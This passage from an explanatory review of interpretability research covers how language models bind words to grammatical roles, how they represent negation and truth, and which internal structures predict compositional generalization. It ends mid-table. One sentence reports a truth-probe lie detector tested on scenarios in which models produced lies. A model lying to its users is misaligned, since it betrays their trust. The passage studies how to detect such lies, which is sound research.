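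Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow at most two such roles, so adding the verb as a third role would require vectors of at least three numbers. According to McCoy and colleagues, unbinding can still be very accurate when the roles are not independent.

The grid need not be visible in a network's units. A network could contain a stretched, rotated and shifted version of it,

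activations = *W* × (filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + *b*,

where the matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every sentence. This is a compositional code, because one rule covers every pair of filler and role. If "hedgehog" has the vector (2, 5), its grid as an object is 2, 2 / 5, 5, whether or not any sentence has used it that way.

Such a code can also produce units that each seem to represent an indivisible pair. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted a tensor formula to language models' activations for sentences like "the actor will see the chef". They used the fitted vectors to calculate the weights of a sparse autoencoder with one unit for each pair, such as "actor as subject". In GPT-OSS-20b, the calculated units were more active for a sentence with their pair than for one without it 99.9% of the time. Finding a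 unit for "actor as subject" therefore doesn't show that the network stores that pair as a separate item, since the underlying code may combine "actor" with "subject" by a general rule.

### Replacing a network's activations with a formula

McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks develop tensor codes without anyone designing them to. They call their method DISCOVER, for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". For a network that reverses lists of letters, it has four steps:

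1. Choose a scheme of roles. In the list Q M Z, the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be positions counted from the left, from the right, or from both ends.
2. Record the activations that the trained network produces for each list.
3. Fit the tensor formula to those activations by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b*. The network itself doesn't change.
4. Substitute the formula's output for the network's activations and check whether the rest of the network still produces Z M Q.

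When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the substitution preserved the correct answer for at least 99.98% of lists in each of ten copies of the network. A formula that gave every letter the same role, and so recorded only which letters were present, did poorly. The number of adjustable values doesn't explain the difference. McCoy and colleagues also tested a formula that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours, and it was less accurate than the one based on position even though it had 729 roles instead of 21.

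They repeated the test with four architectures and three list tasks. Counting from both ends worked in every case, with an average accuracy of at least 97.3%. The formula without positions also worked reasonably well for networks trained only to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Networks thus seem to encode positions mainly when their task depends on them.

McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They studied each model's activations at the full stop that ends a sentence or a list, because they hypothesized that information about the preceding words accumulates there. To test this, they trained decoders like the one described earlier for GPT-OSS. The decoders were always right for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", even when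 the researchers substituted a formula with the roles subject, verb and object.

For more complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, even for decoders trained to output a grammatical analysis. The activations at the full stop therefore seem to encode mainly word order. These results don't show that the language models use this information, since the decoders were new networks trained for the purpose.

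### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model uses such a code by replacing activations inside GPT-OSS-20b while it performed six tasks. The table gives simplified examples.

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code execution | A function that reverses a list, applied to S, M, V | V, M, S |
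| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Change of tense | The spies helped the poet. | The spies help the poet. |
| Question formation | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

The real inputs were harder. Each programming problem, for instance, defined two functions and two lists, so the model had to match each name to its definition. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of the items in each of the other tasks.

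The researchers replaced the model's activations with the formula's output at all 25 layers, for every part of the prompt except the fixed instructions, and then had the model generate its answer. In every task, the best formula kept average accuracy within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

In the best formula, the activations at each word encode that word and all the words before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the activations at "helped" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, as encoded at the verb". Formulas in which each word's activations encode only that word did worse. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles for each task from their own knowledge of arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. The fit shows that a formula with these roles contains enough information for the model to do the task, but the model may not encode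 everything in the formula.

### Editing one part at a time

A formula could match the activations as a whole even if the model treated them as a single block. McCoy and colleagues therefore edited individual parts by subtracting the formula's vector for one filler-role pair and adding the vector for another. The average success rate of 90.3% mentioned earlier covers 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials each.

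Some edits changed a filler. For example, replacing 3 with 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an item to a new role. Moving a letter from one list to another in the programming task worked 95% of the time. In the tense task, moving a relative clause from the object to the subject worked 95.8% of the time, even though a verb in the clause sometimes had to change from singular to plural.

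Editing only the activations at the item's own position worked almost as well as before for changing a filler, but much less often for changing a role. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity seems to be stored mostly at its own position, while information about its role is spread across the activations for several words.

In the language tasks, word-order roles had fitted GPT-OSS's activations almost as well as grammatical roles, so the edits might have succeeded by changing only an item's place in the word order. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues compared edits that change the word order in the same way but the grammar in different ways. One edit moves "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", and another does so in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth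 place. The first edit moves it from the phrase modifying the subject to the object, while the second moves it from the object to the phrase modifying the object.

If only word order mattered, exchanging the two edit vectors would make no difference. The researchers tested eight such pairings, which varied in task, direction of the move and type of phrase. The right vector for the sentence worked 94 to 100% of the time. With prepositional phrases like "behind the tutor", the exchanged vector never worked more than 7% of the time, so the edits clearly depended on grammar. With relative clauses, it worked 0 to 61% of the time. The edits depended on grammar there too, but word order may explain some of their success.

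### New pairs, but only for the formula

A close fit doesn't prove that the network combines roles with fillers by a rule. If the role and filler vectors are long enough, *W* can act as a table with a separate entry for every pair. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For the letter lists, they removed every list with A in first place, every list with B in second place, and so on. They then tested whether the fitted formula could encode lists that contained those pairs.

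Their baseline is the best score the formula could achieve if the network's code for one pair provided no information about any other. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the pairs formed by A, C and D with their positions are new to the formula. The formula can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three places, and only one of the 3! = 6 arrangements is right. With *n* new pairs, the baseline is 1/*n*!, which is 50% for two, 17% for three, 4% for four and 0.8% for five. For a single new pair it is 100%, because only one letter and one place remain, so only lists with several new pairs are informative.

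On lists with several new pairs, the formula clearly beat the baseline for every combination of architecture and list task except the Transformer trained to interleave letters from the two ends of a list. It also clearly beat the baseline in the middle layers of all seven language models, though in the first layer of some models it was at or below the baseline. In GPT-OSS it succeeded on five of the six tasks, failing only on arithmetic. On the items the researchers used to tune the method, the arithmetic formula got 43% right with two new pairs, below the 50% baseline, while the formulas for the other tasks got 94 to 100%. McCoy and colleagues point out that noise or other extraneous factors could cause such failures, so the failures are weak evidence that a code is unsystematic.

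These successes often depended on a penalty that encouraged the formula to use fewer dimensions, which makes it harder to store each pair separately. In tuning tests on three language models, the formula's accuracy on items with five new pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. The researchers ran the final tests on a different set of new pairs, so the tuning doesn't explain the success. They also tried the method on two networks with known codes, one that used tensor products and one that had an unrelated random vector for each pair. The formula fitted both networks on familiar pairs but could handle new pairs only for the tensor-product network.

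All these pairs were new to the formula but not to the network. The list networks had trained on lists with A in first place, and GPT-OSS had presumably trained on many sentences with each of the test nouns as subject. McCoy and colleagues explain that they withheld the pairs to examine the structure of the representations, not to test whether the networks generalize. The results show that networks represent familiar combinations in a code orderly enough that we can predict some parts of it from others. They don't show what happens inside a network when it encounters a combination for the first time.

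### Other accounts of binding in language models

The tensor formula describes finished representations, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks build them by computing tensor products. Other research examines how a language model retrieves one item when given its partner. If a prompt says that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, then asks who loves pie, the model could locate "pie" in the second clause and retrieve the person from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) calls this the *positional* mechanism. Tests on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed that it works well only near the beginning and end of a long list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour.

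Language models combine this mechanism with two others. The *lexical* mechanism uses the word "pie" to find its partner, and the *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer. A model combining all three mechanisms agreed with the language models' next-word probabilities 95% of the time.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied longer passages that describe several relations for each person, such as where someone was born and where they live. They found that Llama and Qwen models arrange the answers in a grid, with one direction for the order in which the people appear and another for the order of the relations. The model's score for an answer fell as they moved its activations away from their original cell. Disturbing these directions reduced accuracy much more than disturbing random ones.

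These accounts may be compatible with tensor codes, since a cell in the grid acts much like a role, and the tensor formula can imitate many related ways of binding. But they suggest a particular pattern of errors. Unlike the lexical signal, an index such as "second person, first relation" doesn't depend on the words involved, so it should work equally well for familiar and unfamiliar pairings, though it should become less reliable as lists grow longer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the order signal and the lexical signal in the part of a language model that matches queries with stored information. It tests the order signal with query words absent from the data used to find that signal, but here too the words were new only to the analysis, not to the model.

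### Orderly codes without generalization

McCoy and colleagues ask why networks, if they have compositional codes, so often fail on new combinations, as the COGS models did with words in unfamiliar positions. They suggest that the code may cover only the combinations in the training data, and illustrate this with the word2vec lookup table described earlier.

The argument also applies to the grids for cats and dogs. Suppose a network stores four separate grids, one for each noun in each role. Suppose also that training on all four pairs has given them the values in the table above. An analyst who knows only three of the grids can work out the fourth. Going from "cats as subject" to "cats as object" copies the first column into the second. Doing the same to "dogs as subject" gives 3, 3 / 1, 1, which is what the network has stored for "dogs as object". The network passes the test of new pairs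 even though it has no rule for combining anything.

Now suppose "dogs as object" never occurred in the network's training. The other three grids could be just as orderly as before, but the fourth would still contain its initial random numbers. The analyst would make the same prediction, and it would be wrong.

In the check with two known networks, the researchers kept the random vectors fixed because training might have made them orderly. The check therefore shows that the method detects a disorderly table, but not that it can tell an orderly table from a rule.

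GPT-OSS starts from the same vector for a word wherever the word appears, so it is not simply a table of pairs. But later layers add the information about roles, and they may do so reliably only for familiar pairs. Similarly, in the image networks that Montero and colleagues tested, the codes were almost perfectly separated for training combinations but misplaced for held-out ones. Alternatively, a network might encode a new pair correctly but misread it in later layers.

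### Withholding pairs from the network itself

An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would train a network on sentences in which certain words never fill certain roles, and fit the formula to the word-role pairs seen in training. They would use the formula to predict the network's activations for the held-out pairs, compare those predictions with the actual activations, and check whether the network's answers are correct.

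| Are the activations for the held-out pair as predicted? | Is the answer correct? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The code extends to new pairs, and later layers can use it. |
| Yes | No | The code extends, but later layers misread it. |
| No | No | The code is orderly only for familiar pairs, as in a lookup table. |
| No | Yes | The network relies on something that the formula leaves out. |

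In the third case, the researchers could also replace the actual activations with the predicted ones. If that corrected the answer, the error would come from how the network encodes the new pair.

Nobody appears to have published this complete experiment. Li and Webb (2026) came closest in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks to continue a pattern. After "dog cat dog, pen cup", the next word should be "pen", because the pattern is ABA. After "dog cat cat, pen cup", it should be "cup", because the pattern is ABB. In some versions, one set of words appeared only in role A during training and another only in role B. The test swapped the two sets, so each of these words had to fill a role it had never filled before, as in Hadley's strong systematicity.

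Li and Webb measured the internal code with a causal intervention. They averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations for a new example. The *flip rate* is how often this edit made the network give the answer that the other pattern requires. For the networks trained with restricted words, they calculated the averages from words in their familiar roles and tested the edit on words in exchanged roles, so the tested combinations were new to both the network and the analysis.

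The flip rate was 98% when every word could fill either role in training and close to zero when every word had a fixed role, although those networks still did almost perfectly on ordinary test items. With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained on fixed roles also failed when the roles were exchanged. They had probably learned which words belong to which role, a shortcut that gives the wrong answer after the exchange. Networks with larger vocabularies generalized well even when trained on fixed roles, presumably because comparing words is easier than memorizing a role for each of thousands of words.

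A low flip rate didn't always mean that a network would fail on new examples. Networks with 100 unrestricted words and two patterns did well on new examples, but their flip rate was only 5% when they first reached 95% accuracy. They seem to have used word statistics that were good enough for the task. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate to 95%, and training for much longer also raised it sharply. Fixed roles may be another case where networks did well despite a low flip rate. The flip rate with fixed roles was near zero, yet large-vocabulary networks passed the exchanged test. However, the flip rate could also have depended on vocabulary size.

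Li and Webb found a similar effect in a task closer to ordinary binding. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network must answer "tall". The flip rate for the code that links each name to its description fell from 100% to 44% when each word appeared in training only as a name or only as a description. The architecture mattered much less than the variety of the data. When the data were varied enough, even a plain network without attention (the Transformer's mechanism for passing information between words) had a flip rate of 100% in both tasks.

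These experiments test whether a network has a general, causally effective code for roles. They don't test whether its activations for a word in a new role match those predicted from other role-filler pairs, so they can't show which row of the table applies. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) does compare the predictability of a network's composed representations with its accuracy on unseen commands, but it tests longer commands instead of new role-filler pairs.

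Another approach is to build the tensor code into the network instead of looking for it afterwards. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) designed a layer that binds and unbinds roles and fillers directly, and withheld combinations such as red squares from training. The task was to change one property of an object to match another object. On the held-out combinations, the new layer had lower error than a standard attention layer or a residual network, even when two of the properties interacted. They supplied the properties by hand and compared only single layers, so a network that had to learn the properties from pictures might not have the same advantage.

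## Negation: detecting an absence and reversing a meaning

"Cats chase dogs" and "cats don't chase dogs" have the same items in the same roles, so a network could bind every item to its role and still confuse a claim with its denial. To tell them apart, it must also represent negation. Researchers use "negation" to mean at least three different things.

Negation in a network can mean three things. An *absence unit* is inactive when a property B is present, like the image units labelled "A and not B". A *"not" detector* is a unit or direction that is active when the input contains the word "not". A *reversal* is an operation that turns the representation of any claim into the representation of its denial. We can tell them apart using four sentences.

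| Sentence | Absence unit for "France" | "Not" detector | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | silent | silent | yes |
| Paris is not in France. | silent | active | no |
| Paris is in Japan. | active | silent | no |
| Paris is not in Japan. | active | active | yes |

Each unit is active for one true sentence and one false one, so neither tracks truth. A reversal would pair each sentence with its negation. If we applied it to the representation of "Paris is in France", the rest of the network should behave as if it had received "Paris is not in France", and likewise for "Paris is in Japan". A reversal should also depend on meaning and not just on the word "not". For example, "The team failed to reach Oslo" denies that the team got there, even though it doesn't contain "not". "Not only did the team reach Oslo, it stayed a week" contains "not" but says that the team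 did get there.

Only a mechanism that reverses a claim's meaning lets us predict how a network will handle the denial of a new claim. A network that has this mechanism and can represent "the team reached Oslo" should also be able to represent "the team did not reach Oslo", even if no training sentence denied that claim. A "not" detector might contribute to such a mechanism, but it might also serve a shortcut. For example, Mu and Andreas found a unit for "nobody" that pushed a network towards answering "contradiction" even when the sentences did not contradict each other.

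Adding the same vector to every claim's representation can't reverse its meaning. Suppose true claims have the value 1 along some direction and false claims have −1. Negation must lower the value of a true claim by 2 and raise that of a false claim by 2, but a fixed vector shifts both values by the same amount in the same direction. The effect of "not" therefore has to depend on the claim, as it does when we multiply the value by −1. Lippl and Stachenfeld's additive models couldn't learn "same or different" for a similar reason.

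### Truth probes on negated statements

Much of the evidence comes from *truth probes*, which researchers train to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations at the end of each statement. Inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth value but changes little else, so a probe that detects a general code for truth should also work on negated statements.

Early probes for truth did not generalize reliably to negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and applied it to LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. They trained probes on affirmative statements about several topics and tested them on a topic they had left out. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the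 sun", they were right 37 to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

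A probe that appears to detect truth may instead detect how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities correlated with their truth at 0.85, but at −0.63 when the statements were negated. A probe that had learned to detect likely text would therefore do well on the affirmative statements and badly on their negations.

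Marks and Tegmark also compared the directions that separate true from false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned in later layers. Probes trained on both kinds of statement generalized better, mainly because they did better on other negated statements.

In a causal test, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false city statements and added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it labels a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B the effect was 0.77, or 0.85 when the averages included negated city statements. A direction from logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, had an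 effect of only 0.13, even though such probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as probes based on the difference in averages. The test edited only affirmative statements, so it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction for negated ones.

### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures by proposing that models encode truth along two directions. Leaving out everything that doesn't depend on truth, we can write their account as

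activation = *t* × *G* + *t* × *p* × *P*,

where *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. *G* is a general truth direction. The contribution of *P* changes sign when the statement contains a negation. Both are easy to estimate, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains. One subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for affirmative and negated statements. The sum of the two results points along *G*, and their difference points along *P*.

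In this account, truth shifts affirmative statements along *G* + *P* and negated statements along *G* − *P*. The dot product of these directions is

(*G* + *P*) · (*G* − *P*) = |*G*|² − |*P*|².

A probe that has learned *G* + *P* from affirmative statements will therefore rank negated statements correctly if *G* is longer than *P*, and in reverse order if *P* is longer. If they are equally long, it will do no better than chance. The same formula accounts for the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark observed.

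Bürger and colleagues found this structure in several Llama and Gemma models and used it to build a lie detector. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure, which finds one direction for truth and one for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), then trains a small classifier on an input's position along both. The detector classified 94% of simple statements correctly. It did about as well on 52 more realistic scenarios in which the model produced the lies, while logistic regression was 79% accurate on those scenarios.

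The balance between *G* and *P* changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked almost all the negated statements backwards. At layer 7, *P* accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and *G* for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, *G* became dominant, and the same kind of probe worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing. They also found that truth directions are much less reliable when checking a statement takes several steps, such as counting or arithmetic.

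Results also differ between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to the models' general capability. The choice of layer may also have affected the results, because they probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found *G* and *P* about equal. The failures of 2023 were real, but they don't show that language models in general lack a common code for the truth of affirmative and negated statements.

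### The exclusive-or problem

The direction *P* corresponds to the logical function exclusive or (XOR). Its coefficient, *t* × *p*, is 1 when the statement either is true or contains a negation, but not both.

| Statement | A: it is true | B: it contains "not" | A XOR B: exactly one holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | yes | no |
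| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | yes |

A and A XOR B have the same values in the two affirmative rows and opposite values in the two negated rows, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish them. A probe that relied entirely on A XOR B would classify every training statement correctly but every negated statement incorrectly.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, argued in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that the problem might go far beyond negation. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that when a language model linearly encodes two features, it often linearly encodes their XOR too, even if the model has no obvious use for the XOR. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's suggestion.

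The claim is surprising because a network with one direction for A and another for B needs a further direction to represent XOR linearly. With only the first two, the four combinations of A and B form the corners of a square. A straight line can cut off one corner, which gives AND or OR, but no straight line separates one pair of diagonally opposite corners from the other, as XOR requires.

If networks have such directions for arbitrary pairs, then a feature that never varies in the training data can still make a probe fail when that feature changes. Suppose we train a truth probe only on statements about geography. "True" and "exactly one of true and about geography" then always have opposite values in the training set, so the probe can use either. If the variation along the two directions is equally strong, the probe will use both equally, and on statements about other subjects the two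 contributions will cancel. To rule this out, we would have to vary every feature the model encodes, which nobody can do.

Marks tested this with LLaMA-2-13B by putting "Alice:" in front of half the city statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, though the model had no evident reason to compute this. The same was true of other arbitrary pairs, such as whether a text ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

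Not every network shows the effect. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, other researchers got probes for XOR above 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one point in training. A probe can reach 75% without any XOR direction, because OR agrees with XOR in three of the four cases. Another researcher tried a similar test on an unnamed company's internal model and also got no higher than 75%.

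Shah replied that the basic features are probably much stronger than their XORs. If the variation along A is twice as large as along A XOR B, a probe that weights each direction by its strength gives training statements a score of 2² + 1² = 5 in the right direction. When B changes, the score falls to 2² − 1² = 3, which is less confident but still correct. Marks's data fit this reply, since "Alice" and "not" were among the three strongest patterns of variation, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements also worked on "Bob:" statements. The probes that failed had been trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones, where *P* is strong.

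Other replies explained how XORs could be readable without the network using them. A commenter called Hoagy suggested that when a network computes many features with shared components, it encodes one feature slightly differently depending on whether another is present. If the difference is systematic, a probe can use it to recover their XOR. Fabien Roger passed artificial features through layers with random weights, and found that XORs became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained one. This agrees with what Kutluozen and colleagues found when they probed random networks. However, when Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, probes could still read "Alice" and "not" but scored no higher than 75% on their XOR, so chance is not the whole explanation.

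Shah also pointed out that XOR with "not" may be what a model needs, because a denial is true when the original claim is false. A readable XOR could therefore be part of a real reversal or a by-product of shared components, and a probe alone can't distinguish the two. The same doubt applies to *G*. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether *G* might be a combination of features that would fail on, say, French text. Bürger answered that nobody can rule this out, although *G* had worked on new topics and new kinds of statement.

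### What "not" does to a model's answers

A model can respond to "not" and still give the wrong answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked whether each model preferred a correct ending to an incorrect one. The models were right on 92 to 97% of the affirmative versions but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation still shifted their preference in the right direction in 95 to 98% of cases, but often not far enough to make them prefer the correct ending.

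Some of the errors came from later layers, where attention promoted words associated with the concept the sentence had excluded. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a well-chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64 and 69%. They found a more promising mechanism in the middle layers of two models. Attention there carried "not" to the word it negates and built a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promoted "solid" and "liquid". The same components also suppressed "gas", but less strongly. This mechanism comes closer to reversing a meaning than a detector for "not" does. However, the sentences were about familiar categories, and the models may have learned many of these opposites individually.

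In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a cruder process behind answers to questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" They tested eight models on negated versions of questions the models had answered correctly. The models repeated the original answer, here "Madrid", in 37 to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, which are recent commercial models but not their makers' strongest. Such questions are odd, and a model might sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake.

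In Gemma-3-12B, negation shifted the activations at the end of the question in much the same direction whatever the answer was. Subtracting that direction brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases. Later components responded to the shift by weakening the retrieval of the original answer, such as "Madrid", and promoting a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". One signal therefore works for many questions, but the mechanism does not determine what each question excludes. The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it mistakenly repeated that answer under negation.

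The best evidence for a reversal comes from Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. Their models receive one or more assumptions and a claim, and must answer "true", "false" or "unknown". If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false and "John visited PlaceB" is unknown. The hypothesis is that models compute

*m* × *p*(assumption) × *p*(claim),

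where *m* is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise, and each *p* is 1 or −1 as before. A result of 1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "unknown". Negating either sentence reverses the answer and negating both restores it, which no fixed shift could achieve.

Doan and colleagues looked for a set of 64 dimensions that encodes whether the two polarities agree. They copied the values from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, this worked more than 99% of the time on events not used in the search. The search used only "did not", but the same dimensions worked at least 98% of the time with other forms, including "never" and "failed to", and a detector for the word "not" could not explain the result for "failed to".

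There are two reasons not to call this a fully general reversal. When both sentences describe the same event, their polarities agree exactly when the answer is "true", so the dimensions may encode only the model's decision. And when Doan and colleagues copied values from prompts with non-matching events, the answer almost always changed, even where it should have stayed the same according to the formula, so the code evidently depends on context.

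On 620 examples from MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, editing the dimensions also moved the preference between "true" and "false" as predicted in 84 to 95% of cases. Correct behaviour carried over to these sentences less well than the internal code did, since Phi-4 Mini answered only 55% of the unedited examples correctly and Qwen3-8B 80%.

### Predicting the denial of a new claim

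An absence unit for B lets us predict how that unit will respond to inputs with and without B, but not how the model will handle denials. If a model has a "not" detector that affects its output, adding "not" should shift the model's preferences, though not necessarily enough for it to choose the right answer. To predict that, we also need to know how strongly the model favours the answer it should reject. Similarly, an agent told to avoid an object could react to the instruction and still approach the object.

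A truth probe that works on negated statements about new topics should also classify other simple denials at the same layer, provided that they don't differ from the training statements in some feature whose XOR with truth is strongly represented. The probe's success doesn't establish what the model will answer, since later layers can override a correct intermediate result.

Edits like those of Doan and colleagues justify more confidence, because they change the model's answers on new events and with new wordings. We can reasonably predict that a model with such a code will reverse its answer when a simple claim about a matching event is negated. But the events were new only in the sense that they weren't used to find the code. The training data probably contained many examples of the same verbs with "did not". To find out whether the reversal extends to claims that were never denied in training,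 researchers would have to train a network on a language in which some verbs are never negated, then test it on negations of those verbs.

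## Measures of internal structure that track generalization

Researchers have to compare many networks to find out whether internal structure correlates with generalization, because a single network provides only one generalization score. They measure some kind of structure in each and check whether the networks with more of it do better on held-out combinations.

Suppose ten networks all name the colours and shapes in their training pictures correctly, but only five correctly name a blue circle, which was not in the training pictures. If we can pick out those five from their activations for red squares, red circles and blue squares, we have a measure that predicts generalization. If we also need their activations for the blue circle, the measure may explain the result but is little use for predicting it, because anyone with a picture of a blue circle can check the network's answer directly.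 If the five successful networks had more varied training pictures than the others, that variety may have caused both the structure in their activations and their correct answers.

### Separate colours and shapes in vision transformers

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) compared six vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Five were already trained on large image collections, and the sixth started from random weights. Each model had to decide whether two objects matched in both colour and shape. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, but each shape appeared in only two colours during training, which left 224 colour-shape combinations unseen.

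The researchers measured separation with a causal intervention. They searched each layer for one part of the activations that encodes colour and another that encodes shape, then copied one of these parts from the activations for one picture into those for another. If two objects differ only in colour, for example, giving one the colour of the other should change the network's answer from "different" to "same". The separation score was the share of these edits that succeeded. Networks with higher scores were more accurate on unseen pairs.

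The networks with higher scores were more accurate on familiar pairs, so the score may reflect how well a network had learned the task in general. An edit can change the answer correctly only if the network can tell "same" from "different". Some of the pictures used to find the edits contained pairs absent from the networks' training on this task, so the score was not a prediction made from familiar pairs alone.

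Lepori and colleagues then trained networks from random weights with extra goals. One goal rewarded the network for encoding colour and shape separately. Another rewarded it for processing each object on its own in early layers and comparing the objects in later layers.

| Extra goal | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6% | 86.1% |
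| Process objects singly, then compare | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Separation raised accuracy on unseen pairs by ten points. But the network without an extra goal was no worse on unseen pairs than on familiar ones, so its main problem was comparing objects in general. Adding the separation goal made the network much better at the task but opened a gap of 8.5 points between familiar and unseen pairs. The gap was only 1.6 points with the goal that did not involve colour or shape.

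In a harder task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. Accuracy on unseen pairs was at most 54.1% with either goal alone and 77.4% with both, compared with 50% for guessing. A separated code was evidently not enough for this task without later layers that could use it.

### Additive codes and varied training data

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two properties of a picture and varied how many of the possible combinations appeared in training. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two of its three combinations, accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations. But in every dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3 to 17%. In a related test, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80% when the networks trained on up to four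 times as many pictures of the same combinations. Adding new values or combinations helped much more.

The researchers also measured how closely each network's code resembled a sum,

activations = vector for colour + vector for shape.

If the code is exactly additive, then

activations(blue circle) = activations(red circle) + activations(blue square) − activations(red square).

Suppose a linear readout gives 1 for red and −1 for blue on the three training objects. Its output for the blue circle must then be 1 + (−1) − 1 = −1, which is correct. The conjunction units in Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem cause errors because they break this equation. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the code is exactly additive and the vectors for the different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn a readout that is correct on all the other combinations.

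Their trained networks became more additive as the training data became more varied.

| Share of combinations in training | Can a probe read both properties? | Is the code additive? | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
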